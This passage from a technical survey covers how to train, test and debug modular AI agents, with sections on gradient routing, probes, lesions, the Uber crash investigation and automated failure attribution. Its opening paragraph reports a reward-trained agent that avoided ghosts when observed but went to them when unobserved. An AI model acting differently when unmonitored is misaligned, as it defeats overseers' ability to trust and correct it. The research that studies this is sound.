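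Another experiment used rewards to train an agent on a five-by-five grid, where it could end up at a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. The researchers could see the outcome in only some of the games. In those games, they updated the matching module, either "diamond" or "ghost", and in the rest they trained the whole agent normally. Afterwards they used only the diamond module. When they could see the outcome 5% of the time, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much information. An agent trained simply with rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could see the outcome and to go to nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

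Routing can work with so few labels because of what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once a module has learned something from the routed examples, it also helps with similar unrouted examples. The error on those examples falls, which weakens the training signal for other parts of the network to learn the same thing. The same process let "find" take over filtering, but here the designer chooses which module takes over.

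Routing one kind of learning into a module doesn't keep other kinds out. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed learning from 20 virology-related words to a small region. Removing the region raised the model's error by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the region had evidently learned much more than virology. After a little retraining, the increase was only 0.03 on web pages but still 0.18 on the biology texts. The results were also sensitive to the choice of examples, region and mask.

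Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, developed a method that doesn't require anyone to assign examples to modules. They divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons and kept only the most active group for each picture, so only that group learned from the final error. To the usual error they added

α · [average H(q(x)) − H(q̄)],

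where q(x) is the distribution of picture x over the groups, q̄ is the average distribution over many pictures, and H is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out. Minimising this expression makes the choice of group clear for each picture but keeps all the groups in use overall.

With 100 kinds of object, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Related kinds, such as different breeds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. When the researchers kept all the groups active during training, the groups still specialised, but they came to depend on each other and didn't work well alone. A designer can't decide in advance which group will handle dogs, so the method is useful when she wants separable parts and doesn't mind what each one does.

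### Adding noise at the interface

Noise makes it harder for one module to control the details of another's work. *MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains motor modules for simulated robots. A "boss" network sends signals to "worker" modules, each of which controls one part of the body, such as a leg. The researchers added random noise to the boss's signals because the workers would have nothing to learn if the boss could send an exact command for every joint.

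They first trained an ordinary controller F by reward. Then they trained the boss B and the workers W to imitate it, by minimising the average of

(W(B(s) + η) − F(s))²,

where s is the robot's current state and η is the noise. This is roughly the usual imitation error plus a penalty for letting the noise affect the robot's movements. A worker can keep the penalty low by coordinating its joints itself and taking only a few broad instructions from the boss. For example, if an arm with five motors pushes a lever, the boss should only have to specify the lever's angle. A new boss for two such arms would then have to learn to coordinate two angles instead of ten motors.

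The effect of the noise depends on the strength of the signal. If the noise has variance σ² and the signal has average power P, each number in the message can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits.

With a signal power of 15 and a noise variance of 1, the limit is 2 bits. If the sending module made its signals ten times as large, the limit would rise to about 5.3 bits, so a designer should also limit their size.

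Tjandrasuwita and colleagues tested whether the workers had learned something reusable by moving them to new robots. They put leg and body modules from a six-legged robot into a twelve-legged one, and finger modules from a four-fingered claw into a five-fingered one. The new robots learned at least as efficiently as they did with two existing methods for transferring controllers, and this benefit required the noise.

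This remedy requires an extra round of training and someone who can divide the robot into sensible parts. It is also less precise than supervision, because noise encourages the worker to handle the details but doesn't determine what the boss's remaining signals mean.

### Giving experts different starting points

The weakest remedy gives each module a role at the beginning and then lets end-to-end training continue. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided the layers of a language model into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They trained it in three stages:

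1. They trained the experts on 3,055 examples selected to give each one a different speciality.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router to choose between them.
3. They trained the whole model end to end on a much larger set of instructions.

The last stage does not penalise an expert for changing its role, but the pattern of expert use stayed consistent. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on mathematics, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. Models whose experts began without specialities tended to perform worse, despite the same training in the last stage.

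The boundaries were less clear for other abilities. In one benchmark, removing the world expert also considerably reduced performance on social tasks. A test based on how neuroscientists locate social reasoning in the brain didn't pick out the social expert, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of examples. The conference version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata et al., 2026) reports the same effects on mathematics in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Overall, these models performed as well as or better than comparable ones.

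This remedy takes few resources, but it may work only for roles that training would tend to separate anyway. Han and colleagues found that ordinary language models already use different neurons for language, formal reasoning and social reasoning. A less natural division, such as separate experts for odd and even numbers, might disappear during the last stage of training.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method depends mainly on what the designer knows. If she knows a module's correct output, she should train the module on it directly. If she knows only which examples the module should learn from, she can route the training signal from those examples to it. If she knows only how detailed the messages between two modules should be, she can add noise or narrow the interface. Different starting points are worth trying when a single large model has to be trained end to end.

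For a *visual module with labelled data*, she should train it on the labels and then freeze it. In the digit agent, the labels are the digits from 0 to 9. If the agent later gets a new camera and the module needs more training, she should keep penalising wrong labels, because the module's role can drift if it is supervised only at the start. She should also include plenty of rare cases, because "find" did badly with safety pins.

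A *working memory with no natural labels* is harder to keep to its role because nobody can say what its internal numbers should be, but the designer does know when the agent needs it. She could let the final error update the memory only in trials where the digit disappears before the agent must act, and block that error from reaching the visual module. She should also ensure that no other module can store a digit between steps, since routing the error won't by itself stop other modules from learning to remember.

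If the memory has to keep two kinds of information apart, such as the digits and the places already searched, she can add a penalty for overlap between two groups of neurons. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes an experiment with two independent memory channels. The network mixed the channels unless training also minimised the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much can be learned about one group's activity from the other's. So far, the evidence comes from fairly simple tasks with two groups.

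For a *motor module trained by reward*, noise at the interface is the best starting point. A reward measures how well the whole agent did, but doesn't show whether a mistake came from the choice of action or from the movement. The designer can train an ordinary controller by reward, then train a high-level controller and a motor module to imitate it together, with noise at the interface between them. She can then freeze the motor module while the rest of the agent learns new tasks. If she wants separate modules for separate skills and can tell which skill the agent used in at least some trials, she can also route the updates from those trials to the matching modules.

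## Testing a module's role and tracing failures to it

An engineer can use five tests to check whether a module performs its role. The first needs only the module and its role description, while the later ones interfere with the running agent. Disabling the module is the best-known test, but it comes last because it reveals the least about what the module computes. The examples below use the digit agent and its role descriptions from earlier. All of the agent's scores are invented.

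### Checking a module on its own

An engineer first tests the module on inputs whose correct outputs she knows. According to its description, the visual module outputs a label, a position and a confidence value for each object. If it labels 970 of 1,000 new pictures correctly, its true success rate is probably within about one percentage point of 97%. She should also check the confidence values, because action selection uses them. About 90% of the labels sent with 90% confidence should be correct. The pictures should come from recordings of the agent at work, since clean test pictures may be easier to label than its usual input.

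The description also lists things the module must not do. To test whether the visual module keeps a digit after it disappears, she can show it a 2 followed by a blank picture, and then do the same with the other nine digits. Its output after the blank should be the same whichever digit came before.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built checks of this kind for agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. Their system, CanTest, measures errors in perception, memory, planning and decision separately. It compares the objects an agent reports with those an image-labelling model detects, and the agent's planned route with one from an expert program. To check decisions, it compares each action with the agent's own plan. An agent that follows a bad plan therefore has a planning error but no decision error, which is the correct result if each module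 has its own role.

Memory is harder to score. CanTest uses a language model to score how closely the agent's description of the past matches a record of what it saw, so some apparent memory errors may be the language model's scoring mistakes.

### Probing for leakage

A module can produce the right outputs and still contain information that it should not have, given its role. To check for this, the engineer trains a small network, called a *probe*, to extract that information from the module's internal state.

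She records the visual module's state during the blank picture in 2,000 trials. She trains the probe on half of the trials to name the earlier digit, then tests it on the other half. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so if the probe is right 60% of the time, the visual module has retained information about the digit.

The agent may not be using that information. Even an untrained network can retain traces of earlier inputs, as the untrained memory in the driving agent did. The engineer can test for this by resetting the visual module's state during the blank. If delayed recall falls from 95% to 70%, the agent was relying on the leak. If recall stays at 95%, the leak has no visible effect yet, but further training could teach the agent to use it.

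A probe may fail because it is too simple to read the information. In this case, the engineer can safely try a larger one, because no probe can recover a digit that has left no trace. She would have to be more careful when testing whether the module had worked something out from its current input, such as the number of loops in a digit, because a large probe might count the loops itself.

### Swapping in a simple reference version

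Next, the engineer replaces the module with something simple that she fully understands, and runs the whole agent again. For working memory, a few lines of code that store up to seven digits in order would be enough. There are three possible results:

- **The agent does better.** The trained memory was probably making mistakes.
- **The agent does equally well.** Either the trained memory works about as well as the code, or the agent doesn't use its memory for this task.
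- **The agent does worse.** Other modules may have relied on something that the trained memory sent but its description doesn't mention, such as the style of the handwriting.

The replacement has to use the same interface, so this test is easier if the modules exchange digit labels than if they exchange latent vectors.

Chi and colleagues swapped one motor process for another in COGENT, the agent that simulates a computer user. With the first, the cursor reached a button in 0.0077 seconds, with no recorded positions in between. With the second, designed to move more like a hand, it took 0.56 seconds and passed through 35 recorded positions. The agent clicked the intended button both times. This is consistent with the motor process controlling how the cursor moves but not where it goes, although they recorded only one run of each version.

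CanTest identifies which error caused a failure by replacing one module's wrong output with the expected output and letting the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds, that error counts as a cause. If several errors qualify, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest. In a separate check on three agents, such replacements repaired between 81.3% and 96.7% of the failures. Decision errors were the easiest to repair and memory errors the hardest.

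Chen and colleagues present these repair rates as evidence that the expected outputs are accurate. But CanTest had already used similar replacements to trace failures to modules, so high repair rates were to be expected.

The reference version should also have no more information than the module it replaces. CanTest's expert route planner has access to the whole map, so if an agent's perception misses a door, the expert can still send the agent through it, and the planning module may appear to be at fault. Attributing the failure to the earliest error helps only if CanTest also detects the perception error and can repair the run by correcting it.

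### Changing what a module has stored

An engineer can make a more specific prediction for a memory. She shows the agent a 2, replaces the stored 2 with a 7 during the delay, and predicts that the agent will draw a 7. In Spaun, she could construct the new memory trace from the known vectors. In a trained memory, she could copy the state from another trial in which the agent saw a 7.

Seeing the agent draw the predicted wrong digit is stronger evidence than a drop in its score, because many kinds of damage can make an agent fail, but few will make it draw that particular digit. If damage only made the agent draw digits at random, the chance of it drawing the predicted one five times in a row would be about 1 in 100,000.

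The engineer should also predict what will stay the same. If the agent saw a 2 and then a 5, changing the first stored digit should not affect the second. The change should also make no difference when the agent copies a digit that is still on the screen. If the agent draws a 7 in 90 of 100 trials but the original 2 in the other ten, another part of the agent probably kept a record of the 2.

### Disabling a module

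Finally, the engineer disables the module and measures which tasks the agent performs worse on. In the delayed-recall task, the agent draws a digit two seconds after it disappears. In the copying task, the agent reproduces the original handwriting while the digit is still on the screen. In this example, the agent also has a tracing module that follows the outline of a visible digit.

| Disabled module | Delayed recall (invented) | Copying (invented) |
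|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 96% |
| Working memory | 20% | 95% |
| Tracing module | 94% | 15% |
| Motor module | 0% | 0% |

The rows for working memory and the tracing module form a *double dissociation*: disabling working memory harms only delayed recall, and disabling the tracing module harms only copying. The tracing result rules out a simpler explanation of the working-memory result, that delayed recall is harder than copying and so almost any damage affects it first.

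The remaining 20% on delayed recall is worth investigating. With ten digits to choose from, guessing would give only 10%. If the agent knows the digit in a fraction p of the trials and guesses in the rest, then

p + (1 − p)/10 = 0.20,

which makes p about 0.11. Some information about the digit seems to survive outside working memory in roughly one trial in nine. With only 100 trials, 20% could still be a lucky result, but if it persists over 1,000, the engineer should go back to the probes and look for a leak.

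If she disables the module by replacing its output with zeros, the other modules may fail because they have never received such a signal. Sending them the module's output from a randomly chosen trial is often better, because it looks normal but carries no information about the current digit. She should also keep training off, or other modules could learn to take over the missing function.

Disabling the motor module ruins both tasks because every answer passes through it, but unplugging the arm would give the same scores. The engineer therefore has to test the module's role at its interface. She can command it to draw each of the ten digits from 20 starting positions and compare the 200 drawings with the intended strokes. She can also repeat one command while varying all its other inputs, to see whether it ever draws a different digit.

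She can also use the interface to test the rest of the agent, by disabling the arm and recording the commands that reach the motor module. If 95% of them specify the right digit, the other parts are still working.

### Lesions in a fully known chip

Disabling parts can mislead even when the experiment works perfectly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so the researchers could compare their results with how it actually works.

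"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed the 3,510 transistors of a simulated MOS 6502 chip one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor" and a "Space Invaders transistor", and could present the pair as a double dissociation.

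Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. The result shows only which circuits each game needed to start, and it would probably not apply to other games.

Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but those transistors had no direct role in controlling it. A probe that finds information in a module can mislead an engineer in the same way. Another method infers influence statistically, from whether one region's activity helps to predict another's. For the game Pitfall, it missed the influence of the chip's accumulator on its registers.

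The experiment is evidence against naming a part after whatever task fails without it, but much weaker evidence against testing a module whose role is already precisely described. The researchers removed single transistors, which are far smaller than modules, and starting a game uses many functions at once. They suggest that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Delayed recall and copying are closer to single operations, though they still differ in more than one way.

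Jonas and Kording point out that engineers have a name for each module on the chip, know where it is, and know how its outputs depend on its inputs. They accept that removing a larger piece, such as a whole graphics chip, might roughly separate its functions from the rest, but they don't think that knowing where a function is located is the same as understanding it. In the invented table, the score of 20% shows that delayed recall needs the working-memory module. The module might store the digit, or it might only tell the agent when to answer. Replacing the stored 2 with a 7 would distinguish between these possibilities.

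### The Uber test car

Tests before use will miss some faults, so engineers also need to trace failures that occur later. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car's software did.

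The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from what objects of that type usually do and from the object's earlier positions, called its *tracking history*. But whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
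|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
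| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software had to work out the woman's direction again from a single position, even though it had been detecting her for several seconds. At an assumed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 1.8 metres sideways between 5.2 and 3.9 seconds before the impact, but only 0.4 metres between 4.2 and 3.9 seconds, the only history the software could use.

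The software detected the danger too late for the car to stop. The car could brake at up to 7 m/s², and its braking could increase by up to 5 m/s² every second. From 45 mph, it would have travelled about 26 metres before reaching full braking and another 16 metres before stopping. At full speed it covered those 42 metres in about 2.1 seconds, so it needed to start braking at least that long before the impact. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for another second because of a feature meant to prevent unnecessary emergency stops.

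The fault with the tracking history arose from the interaction between perception and memory. Perception had detected an object, and the car reported no sensor failures, but tracking could use the object's earlier positions only while its label stayed the same. Testing each part separately could therefore have missed the problem. An engineer would have needed to test them together, for example by replaying a recording of someone crossing the road, changing the label halfway through, and checking that the predicted path stayed the same.

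Investigators could find this fault because the software had separate steps for labelling and path prediction, and the car recorded the result of each. A recording of only the camera images and the steering would have shown that the car failed to stop, but not that it had repeatedly discarded its data on the woman's movement.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then replayed the sensor data from the crash in a newer version. Uber reported that this version would have labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version included other changes, so we can't tell from the replay how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

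Keeping the history might not have been enough. The original design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never labelled the victim as a pedestrian. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, rather than the tracking fault, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Tracing a failure to a software fault therefore doesn't settle who or what was responsible for the accident.

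### Finding the responsible part automatically

The NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash. Developers whose agents fail many times a day need a faster method, and many have tried asking a language model to read the log.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Each agent has its own job, such as browsing the web or reading files, so finding the responsible agent is similar to finding the responsible module. They defined a *decisive error* as one that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success. If a failure had several, they chose the earliest.

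This rule is clear but somewhat arbitrary. In the Uber crash, correcting any one of several errors might have prevented the collision, and the earliest error was not necessarily the most important to fix.

Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion. When language models were used to find the same agents and steps, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for finding the step, at 14.2%. Showing the model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step.

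Later systems are considerably better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a method that maps how the agents influenced one another, and for the older step-by-step method with a newer model, Opus 5. The model did not have the correct answer to the task in any of these tests. Some of the failures came from automatically generated systems, and the rest came from a single system designed by hand.

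| Method | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Hand-designed system: agent | Hand-designed system: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, Opus 5 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Influence graphs, Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

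On the generated systems, whose logs had at most ten steps, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step. Most of the later improvement came from using a better model. The best method still misses the decisive step in about 70% of failures in the hand-designed system.

A model can identify the agent responsible for a failure without understanding what went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading whole logs, named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed system's failures but the right step in only 6.9%. A developer who followed its advice would often work on the agent that failed but try to fix a step that hadn't caused the failure.

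The results are more useful when developers combine them across many failures. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, and all three correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in the hand-designed system. This helps a team decide which agent to work on first, even if the diagnosis of any single failure is unreliable.

Some benchmarks make attribution easier by creating the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Each was produced by inserting one error into a run that had succeeded, so its cause is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on single-agent runs as now "nearly saturated". But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, which can develop gradually or consist of something the agent failed to do.

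Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that such omissions were common. They replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents to look for an action after which success became impossible, and could confirm such an action in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up too early, and by convention the point where it stopped was labeled as the failure. A rule that always picked the last step, without using any of the run's content, therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time.

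Their remedy is to report how much better a method does than the best simple rule:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based only on position.

If a method finds the step 80% of the time and always choosing the last step works 78% of the time, the method's lift is only two percentage points. Several published systems had a clear lift on other sets of failures, but none of the methods Naagarajan and Streif tested had any lift on failures where the agent gave up.

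People also find some failures harder to trace than others. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each failed run. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding tasks averaging 120 steps.

Failures may be easier to diagnose in robots with a few clearly separate stages. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes a method for assigning a robot's failures to planning, navigation or manipulation. Reviewers check the three attempts after each mistake to see whether the robot recovered, and they blame the original error rather than its later consequences. For example, they would not blame the arm for missing a cup if the robot had parked too far from the table.

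*Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that an automatic method for identifying whether a robot's grasping or planning stage caused a failure agreed with people in 49 of 58 failures. The complete system reduced grasping failures from 161 to 19 in 250 attempts, and planning failures from 48 to 32. The system also included other improvements, so these reductions don't measure how much identifying the right stage helped.

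### From a diagnosis to a repair

Some systems also change the part they identify as the cause of a failure. *MetaVideoAgent* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs agents for answering questions about long videos. Each agent has five modules: one organises the video, one finds relevant moments, one examines them, working memory stores the results, and a reasoning module chooses the next step and produces the answer.

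When the agent answers a question wrongly, the system does the following:

1. A "Teacher" model receives the correct answer and the part of the video that contains the evidence. It works out what the agent needed to observe, then finds the earliest step after which the agent's work no longer supported the right answer. It names the responsible module.
2. The Teacher tries to turn the failure into a small test, such as a short clip with a known correct output. If it can't isolate the problem reliably, it keeps the original question as the test.
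3. A second model groups similar failures and chooses one module as the main target.
4. A coding model changes that module, and other modules only where necessary. The system keeps the new version only if it passes the small tests and a comparison on the full set of training questions.

After four rounds of this for each of eight kinds of video, average accuracy on new questions had risen from 38.4% to 51.5%. The best existing video agent in the comparison, which used the same design for all eight kinds, scored 45.1%.

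These gains don't show how often the Teacher blamed the right module. In another experiment, the full system answered 71 of 119 questions about lectures correctly. Without the model that groups failures, it answered 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the step that searches the research literature for better methods, it answered 58. With both of these and the Teacher's reviews removed, it answered 57. Finding better methods seems to have helped much more than diagnosis, at least for lectures, although accuracy varied far more from round to round without any diagnosis.

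The Teacher also has the correct answer and the location of the evidence, which an engineer may not have after a failure in use. Having the correct answer also helped GPT-4o find the responsible agent and step in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

One of the repairs resembles the fix to Uber's tracking software. In videos that present products, the agent sometimes found a promising new moment but answered before the perception module had examined it. Testing the perception module alone would not have revealed a fault. Cui and colleagues report that the system left that module unchanged and changed working memory to keep a list of moments that the agent had found but not yet examined. Before it answers, the reasoning module now has to check this list and send any unexamined moments to perception.

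## What named modules cost compared with a single network

An engineer can repair one module only if someone has divided the agent into modules. That division takes design work that a single network doesn't need, and it can make the agent less capable.

### The case for a single network

The best-known argument against built-in structure comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods eventually outperform others if they can use more computation. Building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system when the amount of computation is fixed, as researchers usually assume, but general methods overtake such systems as computation gets cheaper. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods outperformed programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal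 tract.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent with hand-designed modules makes errors 20 · C^(−0.1) percent of the time and a single network 40 · C^(−0.2) percent of the time, where C is the amount of training computation relative to today's. Today the modular agent makes half as many errors. Their error rates are equal when C reaches 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, and at 2²⁰ the single network makes half as many errors. If the computation that developers can afford doubles every year, the single network matches the modular agent in ten years. Sutton's argument depends on the single network's error falling faster. His evidence for this is historical, and a designer can't use it to predict when the crossover will come for her task.

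Modules can be large trained networks, which also benefit from more computation. Sutton's argument therefore applies mainly to hand-written modules and to the fixed boundaries between trained modules.

Those boundaries have a cost of their own. If the visual module turns a picture X into a message f(X), then for anything Y that the agent needs to know,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about the other. No later module can recover what the message left out. For example, a robot may have to fetch the clean one of two cups. If its visual module reports only each object's class and position, the robot will be right half the time, however good its other modules are. The designer can add a field for dirt once she thinks of it. A single network could learn to use the dirt without anyone having thought of it.

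The inequality applies to the best possible use of each input. A real network with limited training may do better with the message than with the picture, because the picture also contains details that are irrelevant or change between training and use.

Subramanian and colleagues lost some accuracy by making their "find" and "filter" modules more faithful, but freezing most of Dreamer 4 for its last stage of training reduced its performance very little.

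### What modules save

Besides allowing separate testing and replacement, modules can reduce the training data needed. Suppose the digit agent must handle 50 handwriting styles and 20 starting positions of the arm. A single network might need practice with many of the 1,000 combinations, while separate modules need examples of only the 50 styles and 20 positions, or 70 conditions. The difference is usually smaller in practice, because a single network can generalise to combinations it wasn't trained on.

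Separate parameters also protect old skills. Training a single network on a new task can damage what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Luthra points out that engineers can update one module without this interference.

### A comparison in six homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, compared the two approaches on a wheeled robot. They took it to six homes it had never been in and told it to find something, such as a couch or a toilet. A search succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the object, in at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. They tested three systems on the same 60 searches:

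- The *modular system* detects objects in the camera image and marks them on a map of the home, seen from above. A trained network uses the map to choose where to explore, and a conventional planner finds the route.
- The *classical system* has the same map and planner, but always explores the nearest unexplored area.
- The *end-to-end system* uses a neural network to turn camera images, distance measurements and the output of an object detector directly into movements. It learned in simulation from 80,000 human demonstrations.

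The modular system was not new. Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration*, had used it to win a competition in simulated homes, at a time when end-to-end systems struggled to explore and plan ahead. By 2022 the best end-to-end system had almost caught up in simulation, much as Sutton would have predicted. The real homes gave a different result:

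| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 searches, in one home |
| End-to-end, version tested in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues describe the end-to-end result as a drop from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, but those figures belong to different versions of the network. They tried four versions in one home and then tested the best one in all six homes, where it scored 23%. That version had the lowest simulation score of the four. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed in every real search.

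Both systems with named modules, the classical one and the one that learns where to explore, did far better than the end-to-end system. The benefit of learning where to explore is less certain. In eight searches the system with learned exploration succeeded and the classical one failed, and in two the reverse happened. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

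### Why the simulated training failed to transfer

Simulated homes don't look quite like real ones, and Gervet and colleagues measured how this affects object detectors. On a scale where a perfect detector scores 1, a detector trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on such images but only 0.10 on real ones. The end-to-end network had also learned from simulated images, and it had the same difficulty with real images at every step of a search.

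The modular system's exploration network received a map instead of an image. Each cell of the map was five centimetres wide and recorded whether it contained an obstacle or a certain kind of object. A couch looks much the same on this map whether the home is real or simulated. Converting the image to a map discarded most of its information, including the visual differences between simulated and real homes that would have misled the network.

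The same interface also caused failures. Five of the modular system's six failures came from errors in measuring distance. Sometimes these errors made an open doorway appear blocked on the map, and the planner then treated the room as unreachable. The camera image may have shown that the door was open, but the planner received only the map.

The modular design also required less retraining. The researchers could give the modular system a detector trained on real photographs without retraining anything else. They had to retrain the end-to-end system's network, both because they changed its detector and because the robot's camera had a narrower view than the simulated one. The network's original training on human demonstrations had taken three days on 128 graphics processors.

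The map also made the exploration network's problem easier. The network chose a destination only once every 25 steps, or eight times in a 200-step search, and the planner handled the movements in between. With four possible actions at each step, the exploration network would otherwise have had to choose among about 10¹⁵ sequences of actions for each 25-step stretch.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having modules from the effect of hiding the raw image. A single network that received only the detector's output might have transferred better than the one Gervet and colleagues tested, and they acknowledge that they didn't try this.

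### Whether the ranking still holds

The 2022 ranking depended on a shortage of real training data. Gervet and colleagues list three ways to prepare a robot for the real world: training it on real data, varying the simulation so much that the robot learns to ignore the simulation's peculiarities, or hiding the unrealistic details behind an interface. They chose the third for navigation because a robot learning to move around real homes would need constant supervision. For grasping, where a failed attempt does little harm, researchers were already training end-to-end systems on real robots.

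Developers now have much more real data. Figure's humanoid robots, whose networks pass latent vectors to one another, did much better in unfamiliar homes after pretraining on human behaviour. This suggests more realistic data can remove much of the weakness that Gervet and colleagues found. But the chores were different and the test included no map-based system, so nobody can compare the robots' success rate with the modular navigator's. It is still unknown which approach would do better if both used today's data.

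Current robots can also fall between modular designs and single networks. Google's Gemini Robotics models keep one readable boundary, between planning and movement, and let training determine most other divisions.

### Parts that nobody designed

If a single network developed distinct parts on its own, engineers might get some of the benefits of modules without designing them. The strongest evidence for such parts is Han and colleagues' finding that disabling the neurons most important to a language model for one task mainly harms performance on similar tasks.

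To find these neurons, they built pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron i, they then calculated

(activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × ∂L/∂z_i,

where the last term measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity z_i would affect the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the detail that changed and also influences the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

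The sets of important neurons for two tasks of the same kind overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Two sets chosen at random would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks of different kinds share many more important neurons than chance would produce.

The effect of disabling a task's neurons varied between the four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Fall in accuracy on the same kind | Fall in accuracy on other kinds |
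|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall figure of 25.9% for tasks of the same kind mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 comparisons. If the four kinds of task counted equally, the average would be about 19%. The evidence for a separate social part is fairly weak, since disabling its neurons left most of the social ability intact.

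Han and colleagues used GPT-2 to check whether the groups might merely reflect vocabulary, since social problems mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. GPT-2 is an older model that represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning problems. It separated language from everything else, but it didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This suggests that the division between kinds of reasoning depends on being able to do the tasks.

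Han and colleagues think the parts may develop because they reduce interference. If different neurons handle arithmetic and social reasoning, learning about one is less likely to disrupt the other. Brains also save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, but a language model's training doesn't reward this, so saving energy can't be why the parts develop there. Han and colleagues chose the four kinds of task to match four networks in the human brain. For many individual tasks, nobody has tested which network people use, so the match with the brain is less certain than the division into parts.

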